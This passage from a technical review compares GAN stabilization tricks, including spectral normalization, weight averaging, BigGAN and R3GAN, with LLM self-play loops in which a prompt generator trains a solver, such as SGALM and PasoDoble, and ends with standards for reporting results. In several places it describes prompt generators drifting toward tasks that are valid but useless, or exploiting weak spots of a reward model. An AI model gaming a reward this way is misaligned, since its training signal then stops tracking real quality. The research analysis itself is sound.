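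The two uses of the reference bugs worked better together than separately. Practice on the bugs by itself raised the average from 29.1 to 29.5, and the similarity bonus by itself raised it to 30.9, but together they raised it to 36.1. Using as few as 50 reference bugs still helped.

Restricting the bugs more tightly did not have the same effect. When the prompt generator could choose only from a fixed set of code changes, the average fell to 23.4, below the untrained model's. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* instead gets its realism from the setting, with one agent inserting and repairing bugs in real code repositories.

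### A discriminator that still sees real data

*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) keeps the original GAN loss for the discriminator, with real samples in every update. In its method, SGALM, one language model reads four real examples and writes a new one, such as a mathematics problem with its solution. The same model also acts as the discriminator. It receives a real or generated example and has to answer "Real" or "Fake", and the relative probability of the two words gives the score $D$. The generator's update uses reinforcement learning.

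| Training of a 3B model | School mathematics | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 48.0 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the real examples | 68.6 | 51.4 | 71.6 |
| Only the discriminator's update | 69.8 | 49.2 | 73.2 |
| Only the generator's update | 70.6 | 52.6 | 73.5 |
| SGALM | 72.7 | 53.0 | 75.1 |

The discriminator improved faster than the generator from the start. Before training, real and generated samples both averaged near 0.99. After one iteration, generated samples scored below 0.2, while real ones still scored above 0.9. New real samples scored about the same as those in the training set, so the discriminator had not simply memorized its data. Wu and colleagues kept the generator learning by standardizing the scores within each batch, so only the differences between generated samples counted. Like the substitute loss in GANs, standardizing enlarges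 the signal without making it more accurate.

They also report that the generator did not collapse. In one iteration, 28 per cent of its mathematics problems began with a bakery, but only 1.25 per cent with a bakery that makes cupcakes. These figures rule out a generator that repeats one problem, but not a partial collapse. At the GAN equilibrium, bakeries would be as common among generated problems as among real ones. The untrained model showed a similar tendency, so the game may have failed to correct an existing imbalance.

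The discriminator was useful as a filter. Wu and colleagues generated eight times as many problems as they needed, kept those the discriminator scored highest, and trained a smaller model on them and the real data. With real data alone, the smaller model scored 57.2 per cent on school mathematics. Adding four times as many filtered problems raised the score to 59.7, while adding the same number of unfiltered problems from the untrained model lowered it to 54.3. The standard errors are about 1.4 points, so the harm from unfiltered data is clearer than the benefit of filtered data.

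SGALM is closer to a GAN than any of the prompt loops above, but it imitates a dataset rather than searching for prompts that are hard for the solver. A loop could do both by adding a difficulty reward, but the prompt generator might again produce harder but less realistic prompts.

### The case for gates and the case for rewards

*Survive or Collapse* concludes that stability depends on the data, not the reward, and that work on better rewards treats a symptom. Its seven runs don't support a claim that broad, because they varied who supplied the correct answers but never changed how the reward depends on difficulty or added a judge of prompt quality. The runs do show that a reward can't be trusted when the task has no definite answer.

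Lean checked every proof for Bailey and colleagues, and unit tests checked every bug for Choi and colleagues, yet both prompt generators drifted towards tasks that were valid but of little use. A filter catches only the faults it tests for, and a reward for difficulty can push the prompt generator to change anything else about the tasks.

That suggests using gates for some requirements and rewards or prompt examples for others. A program that gives different outputs on different runs should never enter training. A gate can guarantee this, but a penalty can't, because a large enough difficulty reward could outweigh it. Realism and relevance are matters of degree, and a strict cut-off on them would shrink a supply that may already be below 1 per cent of proposals. They fit better in the reward or in the examples given to the prompt generator. None of these experiments fully combined the two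 remedies, for instance by adding a Guide to an ungated Python loop, so the relative value of each is still unknown.

### What could serve as a gate for preferences

When quality is a matter of preference, no interpreter can confirm that a prompt has a correct answer, so a gate would have to test whether one answer is reliably better than another. The Python gate runs each program twice, but scoring an answer twice with the same reward model wouldn't test reliability, because the score would be the same both times.

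Separate judges could replace the second run. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two answers 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 58 per cent of pairs, and when they agree they are right 84 per cent of the time. Three such judges are unanimous on 37 per cent of pairs, and are then right 93 per cent of the time. If the answers are equally good, two judges still agree half the time by chance, and three agree a quarter of the time. The gate should therefore require agreement on several pairs per prompt.

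This gate can fail when the judges share an error. If they all prefer longer answers, they will agree most strongly on prompts where length misleads them. The gate will then admit those prompts, which are weak spots of the reward model, and reject prompts on which the judges reasonably disagree. Using judges trained on different data would help, as would pairing answers of similar length.

A simpler gate could screen out meaningless prompts. Language Self-Play already rewards clear prompts, but the prompt generator can make up the reward it loses on an unclear prompt by making the prompt harder. A gate would make clarity a requirement, which would stop nonsense but not clear requests whose answers the reward model misjudges. Kuba and colleagues say that the reward model's judgement limits how good the solver can become.

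A discriminator trained on real user requests could reject prompts that no user would send. This would restore the GAN's anchor to real data, but it would also reject unusual requests that are worth practising. And a realistic prompt can still fall in a weak spot.

Human checks on a small sample would be the closest substitute for the interpreter. After each round, people could compare pairs of answers to some of the new prompts, and the gate could exclude prompt types on which the reward model often disagrees with their choices. With 50 comparisons per type, an agreement rate of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 6.5 points. That is precise enough to exclude types where the reward model is close to guessing, but not to detect a small bias that the prompt generator could exploit over many rounds.

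## Which stabilization tricks held up

Gates and outside data change what the players train on, but most GAN research on stability changed the losses, networks and updates. By 2017 researchers had many such tricks but no agreement on which worked, because few comparisons tuned every method equally.

### Equal tuning budgets

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, using the same computing budget and nearly the same networks for each. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and other options, then trained with the best setting 50 more times from different random starting weights. They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through a trained image classifier, fits a normal distribution to the features of each set, and measures the distance between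 the two distributions. A lower FID is better, and it rises sharply when kinds of image are missing from the generated set. The table shows the average FID for four of the losses.

| Loss | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax loss | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating loss | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein, clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
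| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The ranking of the four losses changes with the dataset. The Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty is the worst on digits and the best on faces. Lucic and colleagues conclude that tuning and computing budget explain more of the reported progress than new algorithms, and that no loss consistently beats the non-saturating one from 2014.

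The second conclusion is stronger than their table supports. The Wasserstein loss with clipped weights has the lower average on all four datasets, and on three of them the gap is far larger than the variation between 50 runs could explain. But its best settings did not transfer well from one dataset to another, whereas those of the non-saturating loss did, so someone who can run only a few trials might do better with the older loss.

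The number of settings tried matters because researchers usually report their best result. If scores across settings follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 settings is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 better. A method tried with 100 settings instead of 10 would therefore have a reported score almost a full standard deviation better, even if the method itself were no better.

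*A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to deeper networks and harder images, and varied the methods that restrain the discriminator. Spectral normalization, which limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change, improved the images most reliably. Gradient penalties often helped but did not make training stable, and their strength was hard to tune. In one comparison, reaching an FID below 100 took at least six trials with a gradient penalty, while spectral normalization reached a better score in two. Batch normalization, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread in the current batch, made results worse when used in the discriminator.

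These rankings come from the best 5 per cent of trained models, so they are better evidence of how good each method can get than of how often it fails. Kurach and colleagues also found that research groups computed FID in different ways, which could shift a score by more than 10 per cent. Several years later, *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library that can reproduce 30 existing GANs, listed practices that still made GAN comparisons unfair.

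### Spectral normalization

A discriminator passes an image through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and then applies a simple function such as ReLU. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

$$\sigma(W)=\max_{h\neq0}\frac{\|Wh\|}{\|h\|}$$

ReLU never stretches distances, so the slope of the whole network can't exceed the product of its layers' spectral norms. For example, if the norms are 2, 3 and 0.5, the slope is at most 3. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) sets every norm to 1, which limits the slope to 1.

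1. The method estimates $\sigma(W)$ for each layer by power iteration. It multiplies a vector by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, and rescales the result to length 1. Repeating this turns the vector towards the direction that $W$ stretches most.
2. It divides $W$ by the estimate.
3. The discriminator scores images with the divided weights, and backpropagation runs through the division to update the original ones.

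A gradient penalty limits the slope of the GAN discriminator only at the points sampled during training, and those points move as the generator changes. Spectral normalization limits the slope everywhere and takes less computation.

The discriminator can be much flatter than the limit requires. If one layer keeps the first coordinate of a vector and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a spectral norm of 1, but together they shrink the whole vector to a tenth. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019) found a related problem in practice in *Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs*. They trained spectrally normalized GANs in 26 settings, and ten collapsed. In those ten, most singular values of the discriminator's weight matrices shrank towards zero while the largest stayed at 1, so the discriminator used only a few features of each image.

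On CIFAR-10, all four settings with the smallest discriminator collapsed, compared with none of the ten with the two largest. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shrinking causes the collapse, because their method for keeping the other directions large prevented it. But the shrinking and the collapse began at almost the same time, so something else may have caused both.

### BigGAN and the price of stability

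In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) built BigGAN by enlarging an existing spectrally normalized GAN. They measured quality partly by Inception Score, which is high when a classifier confidently recognizes each image and the images cover many classes. An eightfold larger batch raised the score from 52.5 to 76.9, and wider networks with some smaller changes raised it to 99.3. But training now collapsed under settings that had been stable at small scale, after 732,000 iterations with the larger batch and after about 165,000 with the wider networks and other changes.

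Brock and colleagues could prevent the collapse, but doing so made the images worse. The R1 penalty at its usual strength of 10 made training stable but cut the Inception Score by 45 per cent. Even at a strength of 1, the weakest that avoided sudden collapse, the score fell by 20 per cent. Other restraints on the discriminator worsened the images similarly, and restraining only the generator did not prevent the collapse. So they let training run without the penalty and used a checkpoint saved just before the collapse.

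The discriminators had also memorized the training images. They classified more than 98 per cent of them correctly but did no better than guessing on new real images. Brock and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, since the discriminator is meant to provide a training signal for the generator, not to generalize.

Early stopping works only if some score shows when the model starts getting worse. For an image GAN, researchers can get that score at any time by comparing its output with real images. In a prompt loop, the rewards often keep rising while the solver gets worse, so knowing when to stop requires a separate set of problems with reliable answers.

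### Averaging the generator's weights

Weight averaging leaves training unchanged and only alters which model is used afterwards. Alongside the current weights $\theta$, the computer keeps a second set, the exponential moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta_{\text{avg}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta$$

After each update, the average moves a small step towards the generator's current weights. With $\beta=0.9999$, it reflects roughly the last 10,000 updates. The discriminator never scores the averaged generator, so the average can't affect training.

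Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, show that in the game $xy$, the exponential moving average of the players' parameters follows a smaller circle around the equilibrium but never reaches it. The circle shrinks as the averaging window gets longer relative to the cycle. With alternating steps of size 0.1, one cycle takes about 63 steps, and the average circles at a tenth of the players' distance from the equilibrium when $\beta=0.99$ and at a hundredth when $\beta=0.999$.

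On CIFAR-10, averaging lowered FID from 16.8 to 12.6. An equal average of all later updates reached only 16.6, probably because it mixed weights from regions too far apart. In a test with 16 clusters of points, the ordinary generator dropped some clusters, recovered them and dropped others, while the averaged one covered them more steadily. The table shows its distance from the data, where lower is better.

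| Training method | Latest weights | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Optimistic updates | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Penalty towards zero slope | 0.036 | 0.025 |

Optimistic updates provably converge in simple games, but here they did slightly worse than ordinary training. Averaging improved every method, even those meant to remove cycles, so those methods were probably still cycling. Averaging can't help a generator that is cycling around a poor solution. On ImageNet, it improved the generator's FID, but most of the images were still unrecognizable.

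### R3GAN

Many later GANs combined a long list of these tricks. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, by Huang and colleagues, examines how many a modern GAN needs. Their model, R3GAN, uses the relativistic loss with the R1 penalty and a second penalty, R2, which limits the discriminator's slope at generated samples instead of real ones.

"The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!" proves that either gradient penalty, R1 on real samples or R2 on generated ones, is enough for convergence near the equilibrium. On stacked MNIST, however, training with R1 alone diverged early, with both the relativistic and the classic loss. The proof assumes that generated samples already resemble real ones. Early in training they don't, and R1 does little to restrain the discriminator away from the real samples. Training with both penalties was stable.

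Huang and colleagues then removed ten features from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN for faces. These included special ways of feeding in noise, extra penalties, and a statistic that shows the discriminator how varied each batch is. They added the new loss and replaced the old network design step by step.

| Version, trained briefly on faces | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.5 |
| Ten features removed | 12.5 |
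| New loss added | 11.7 |
| Modern network | 9.9 |
| Wider layers within the same size | 7.0 |

Only 0.8 of the 5.4 points gained after the removal came directly from the loss. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the better network possible, but their sequence of experiments doesn't include the new network with the old loss, so it doesn't show whether the new network needed the stable loss.

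With full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces at 256 by 256 pixels, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It scored 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 by 64, where EDM, a strong diffusion model, scored 2.23. These comparisons set a tuned model against published scores, so they don't meet the standard of equal budgets. Huang and colleagues did not test the model on ImageNet at higher resolutions, where BigGAN had become unstable.

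R3GAN keeps weight averaging and a penalty on the discriminator's slope but uses no normalization layers. So restraining the discriminator and averaging the generator's weights have held up well, while many other tricks seem to have compensated for weak networks.

### A warning from text GANs

From about 2017, researchers also trained GANs to write text, using reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through discrete words. The contest between these GANs and ordinary language models is over, since today's large language models learn by maximizing the likelihood of the next token before any preference training. But the mistakes in the early comparisons are still relevant to prompt generators.

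Most early papers measured only the quality of single sentences. In one common test, an artificial language model produced the training data, so researchers could compute exactly how probable each generated sentence was under that model. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how easily a model could pass this test. The table gives the average negative log-probability, where lower counts as better.

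| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At normal temperature, the GANs seemed to improve on likelihood training. Lowering the temperature put the likelihood-trained model well ahead without further training. The best score came at a temperature so low that a model writes practically the same sentence every time.

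Caccia and colleagues sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. Likelihood training beat the GANs across the whole range, even though it had only a sixth as many tuning trials as Caccia and colleagues' own GAN. A later text GAN, from *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), narrowed the gap, scoring slightly better than likelihood training on one overall measure and worse on others.

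A trained prompt generator could look better for the same reason. If training only makes its likeliest questions even more likely, lowering the untrained model's temperature might give the same result. A fair test would compare the trained and untrained models at several temperatures, plotting the share of usable questions against their diversity.

### PasoDoble

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, introduced PasoDoble, a loop for mathematics with separate networks for the prompt generator and the solver. In their announcement of the method, Zhang and colleagues call it GAN-style training. The prompt generator reads a passage from a mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. The solver makes six attempts, and an attempt counts as correct if it matches the prompt generator's answer. If $p$ is the pass rate, the prompt generator earns

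$$1.1-p+0.2\,d$$

where $d$ is the share of the last 100 questions that have little wording in common with the new one. The reward is zero if $p$ is 0.2 or less or $d$ is below 0.3. With six attempts, at least two must therefore match. This threshold also removes many wrong answers. According to GPT-5-mini, 31 per cent of the stated answers were correct below the threshold and 73 per cent among the questions that the solver trained on.

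Zhang and colleagues compared two schedules. In the first, the prompt generator and the solver update together for up to 600 steps. In the second, the generator trains for 10 steps against a frozen solver, and the solver then trains for 5 steps on the stored questions. Before this training, both models practised the required format on about 2,000 examples written by Qwen3-14B and checked by GPT-5-mini. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

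| Qwen model | Before training | After format practice | Updated together | Updated in turns | Prompt generator frozen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.7 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.6B | 20.8 | 14.1 | 22.6 | 23.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 21.5 | 19.2 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 24.0 |
| 1.7B | 26.8 | 24.6 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 36.1 |
| 3B | 24.6 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 4B | 35.3 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 46.8 |

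The first column is not strictly comparable with the rest because only the untrained models received worked examples (four with each question). For the largest model, the format practice alone accounted for about 6 of the 16 points gained.

Further tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model changed one part of the loop at a time.

| Version, updated together | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 38.3 |
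| No passages to read | 37.0 |
| One model in both roles | 35.1 |
| No diversity reward | 34.7 |
| Random rewards, but zero for a badly formatted answer | 32.2 |
| Entirely random rewards | 0.8 |

The rewards in the second-last row contain no information about whether an answer is right, yet the solver's score rose from 24.6 to 32.2, more than half of the full method's gain. Much of the improvement in this model therefore seems to come from learning to present answers properly. The passages helped the four larger models but not the two smallest, perhaps because their reading comprehension was too weak for them to write correct answers.

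Zhang and colleagues say that PasoDoble keeps improving for much longer than R-Zero, which they describe as decoupled and not adversarial. But they also call R-Zero a variant of their own turn-taking schedule, and their tables don't include a run of R-Zero. The improvement also didn't last as long as the number of steps suggests. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the 1.7-billion-parameter solver reached about 63 per cent by step 120 and then fluctuated between 61 and 67 per cent.

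### Counterparts in prompt loops

Only some GAN stabilization methods have a close counterpart when both players are language models. KL penalties come from preference optimization, but they are also meant to stabilize training.

| Method in a prompt loop | Related GAN method | Evidence in prompt loops |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the prompt generator throughout | None in common use | Tested, lowers scores |
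| Freezing each player in turn | Alternating updates | Tested, smoother training but no clear gain |
| KL penalty | Damping of the players' movement | Mostly assumed |
| Slower updates for one player | Two learning rates | Mostly assumed |
| Averaged copy of the solver | Weight averaging | By analogy only |
| Smoother reward model | Spectral normalization, gradient penalties | No clear counterpart |

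The evidence against freezing the prompt generator throughout training is strong. In PasoDoble, the frozen version scored lower with all six models on each of the three larger tests, so the result doesn't depend only on the other three, which have just 30 or 40 questions each. R-Few and the theorem-proving loop gave the same result.

Freezing the players in turn had a less obvious effect. The solver's reward rose more steadily than with joint updates and varied about a third less over the run, but part of this steadiness came simply from practising repeatedly on stored questions. Joint updates gave higher final scores for four models, and taking turns did for two. The two schedules also differed in training length, since taking turns allowed the solver at most 300 updates instead of 600.

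In one run, Zhang and colleagues deleted a stored question once the solver answered it correctly every time or stopped improving on it. The average fell from 39.6 to 32.7. They suspect that the rule discarded difficult questions too early. The rule also ended a solver phase whenever the stored questions ran out, so the average may have fallen because the solver trained less.

KL penalties have the weakest evidence relative to how often researchers rely on them. Some runs of Language Self-Play degenerated despite a penalty on both roles. PasoDoble set the penalty to zero for both players and trained for hundreds of steps without degenerating. So the penalty doesn't always prevent degeneration, and some loops can train without it. PasoDoble had other restraints, though, including the passages and the two thresholds, and most of its stated answers were correct. A loop that relies on a reward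 model probably needs the penalty more, because the penalty also keeps answers in the range where the reward model's scores are accurate. Separate runs of the same loop with no penalty, a fixed reference and a moving reference would show how much each contributes.

The case for slower updates comes from the two time-scale rule for GANs. Among language-model loops, GPO gave the prompt generator twice as many updates as the other player, J-Zero gave the solver three times as many, and PasoDoble gave both players the same learning rate. The loops also differ in their rewards, tasks and models, so these choices can't be compared across them.

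An averaged solver would be easy to try, because one run can maintain several averages without changing training. It should help if the solver keeps losing and relearning skills. In mathematics, though, these loops have mostly settled on a narrow range of prompts instead of cycling. Averaging similar, poorly trained solvers would produce one no better than the latest.

Smoothing the reward model is the hardest idea to transfer, because no gradient reaches the solver through the text of its answers. Merely compressing the scores, such as by halving every score in a group, would change neither GRPO's advantages nor which answers DPO treats as best and worst. Useful smoothing would have to change the scores relative to each other. The paraphrase training of Tamber and colleagues does this, but their tests did not include a prompt generator.

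### Standards for reporting results

The GAN comparisons and the results of PasoDoble suggest several standards for future experiments with prompt loops.

Competing methods should be compared at equal total compute, including the compute used for tuning. A loop uses compute to write questions, make every attempt at them and score the answers, so matching the number of solver updates does not match total compute. The most informative baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on existing questions with the same total compute. If outside models write examples or check answers, the comparison should account for their use too.

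Each method also needs several runs from different random seeds. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which is larger than many of the effects in PasoDoble's tables. Those tables give one figure per setting and no spread between runs. With eight runs per method, the standard error of the difference falls to 1 point, and a 2-point difference starts to be evidence of a real effect. Researchers should also report how many runs collapsed. In the study by Lucic and colleagues, one loss had an average FID of 87 on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 47. Reporting only the best run would have hidden that spread.

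Papers should report the final checkpoint alongside any better one from earlier in the run. If a solver's true ability stays flat and its measured score varies by 2 points, the best of 12 checkpoints will score about 3 points above the average by chance. In PasoDoble's main results, the 66.7 per cent reported for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 is the peak of its training curve, at step 360. Stopping early is legitimate, as BigGAN showed, but the checkpoint should be chosen on a separate validation set, and the baselines' checkpoints should be chosen the same way.

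Runs should continue well after scores stop rising. A three-round experiment would not have shown that J-Zero levelled off with a frozen judge or that R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter solver got worse.

Averages can hide a collapse on the task the loop trains on, as happened in *Survive or Collapse*. Simple averages also give small tests too much weight, and in PasoDoble 100 competition questions make up half of the average. Results outside the training domain are worth reporting separately. On two sets of graduate-level questions, mostly in science and other subjects, PasoDoble raised the average by about 2.5 points for two of its six models and by less or not at all for the rest.

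Model size is one limit of this evidence. PasoDoble's models had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and most of the loops in earlier sections used models with 9 billion or fewer. PasoDoble's gains generally grew with size, which is encouraging, but BigGAN collapsed under settings that had been stable in smaller networks. A schedule that is stable at 4 billion parameters could therefore fail in a much larger model.
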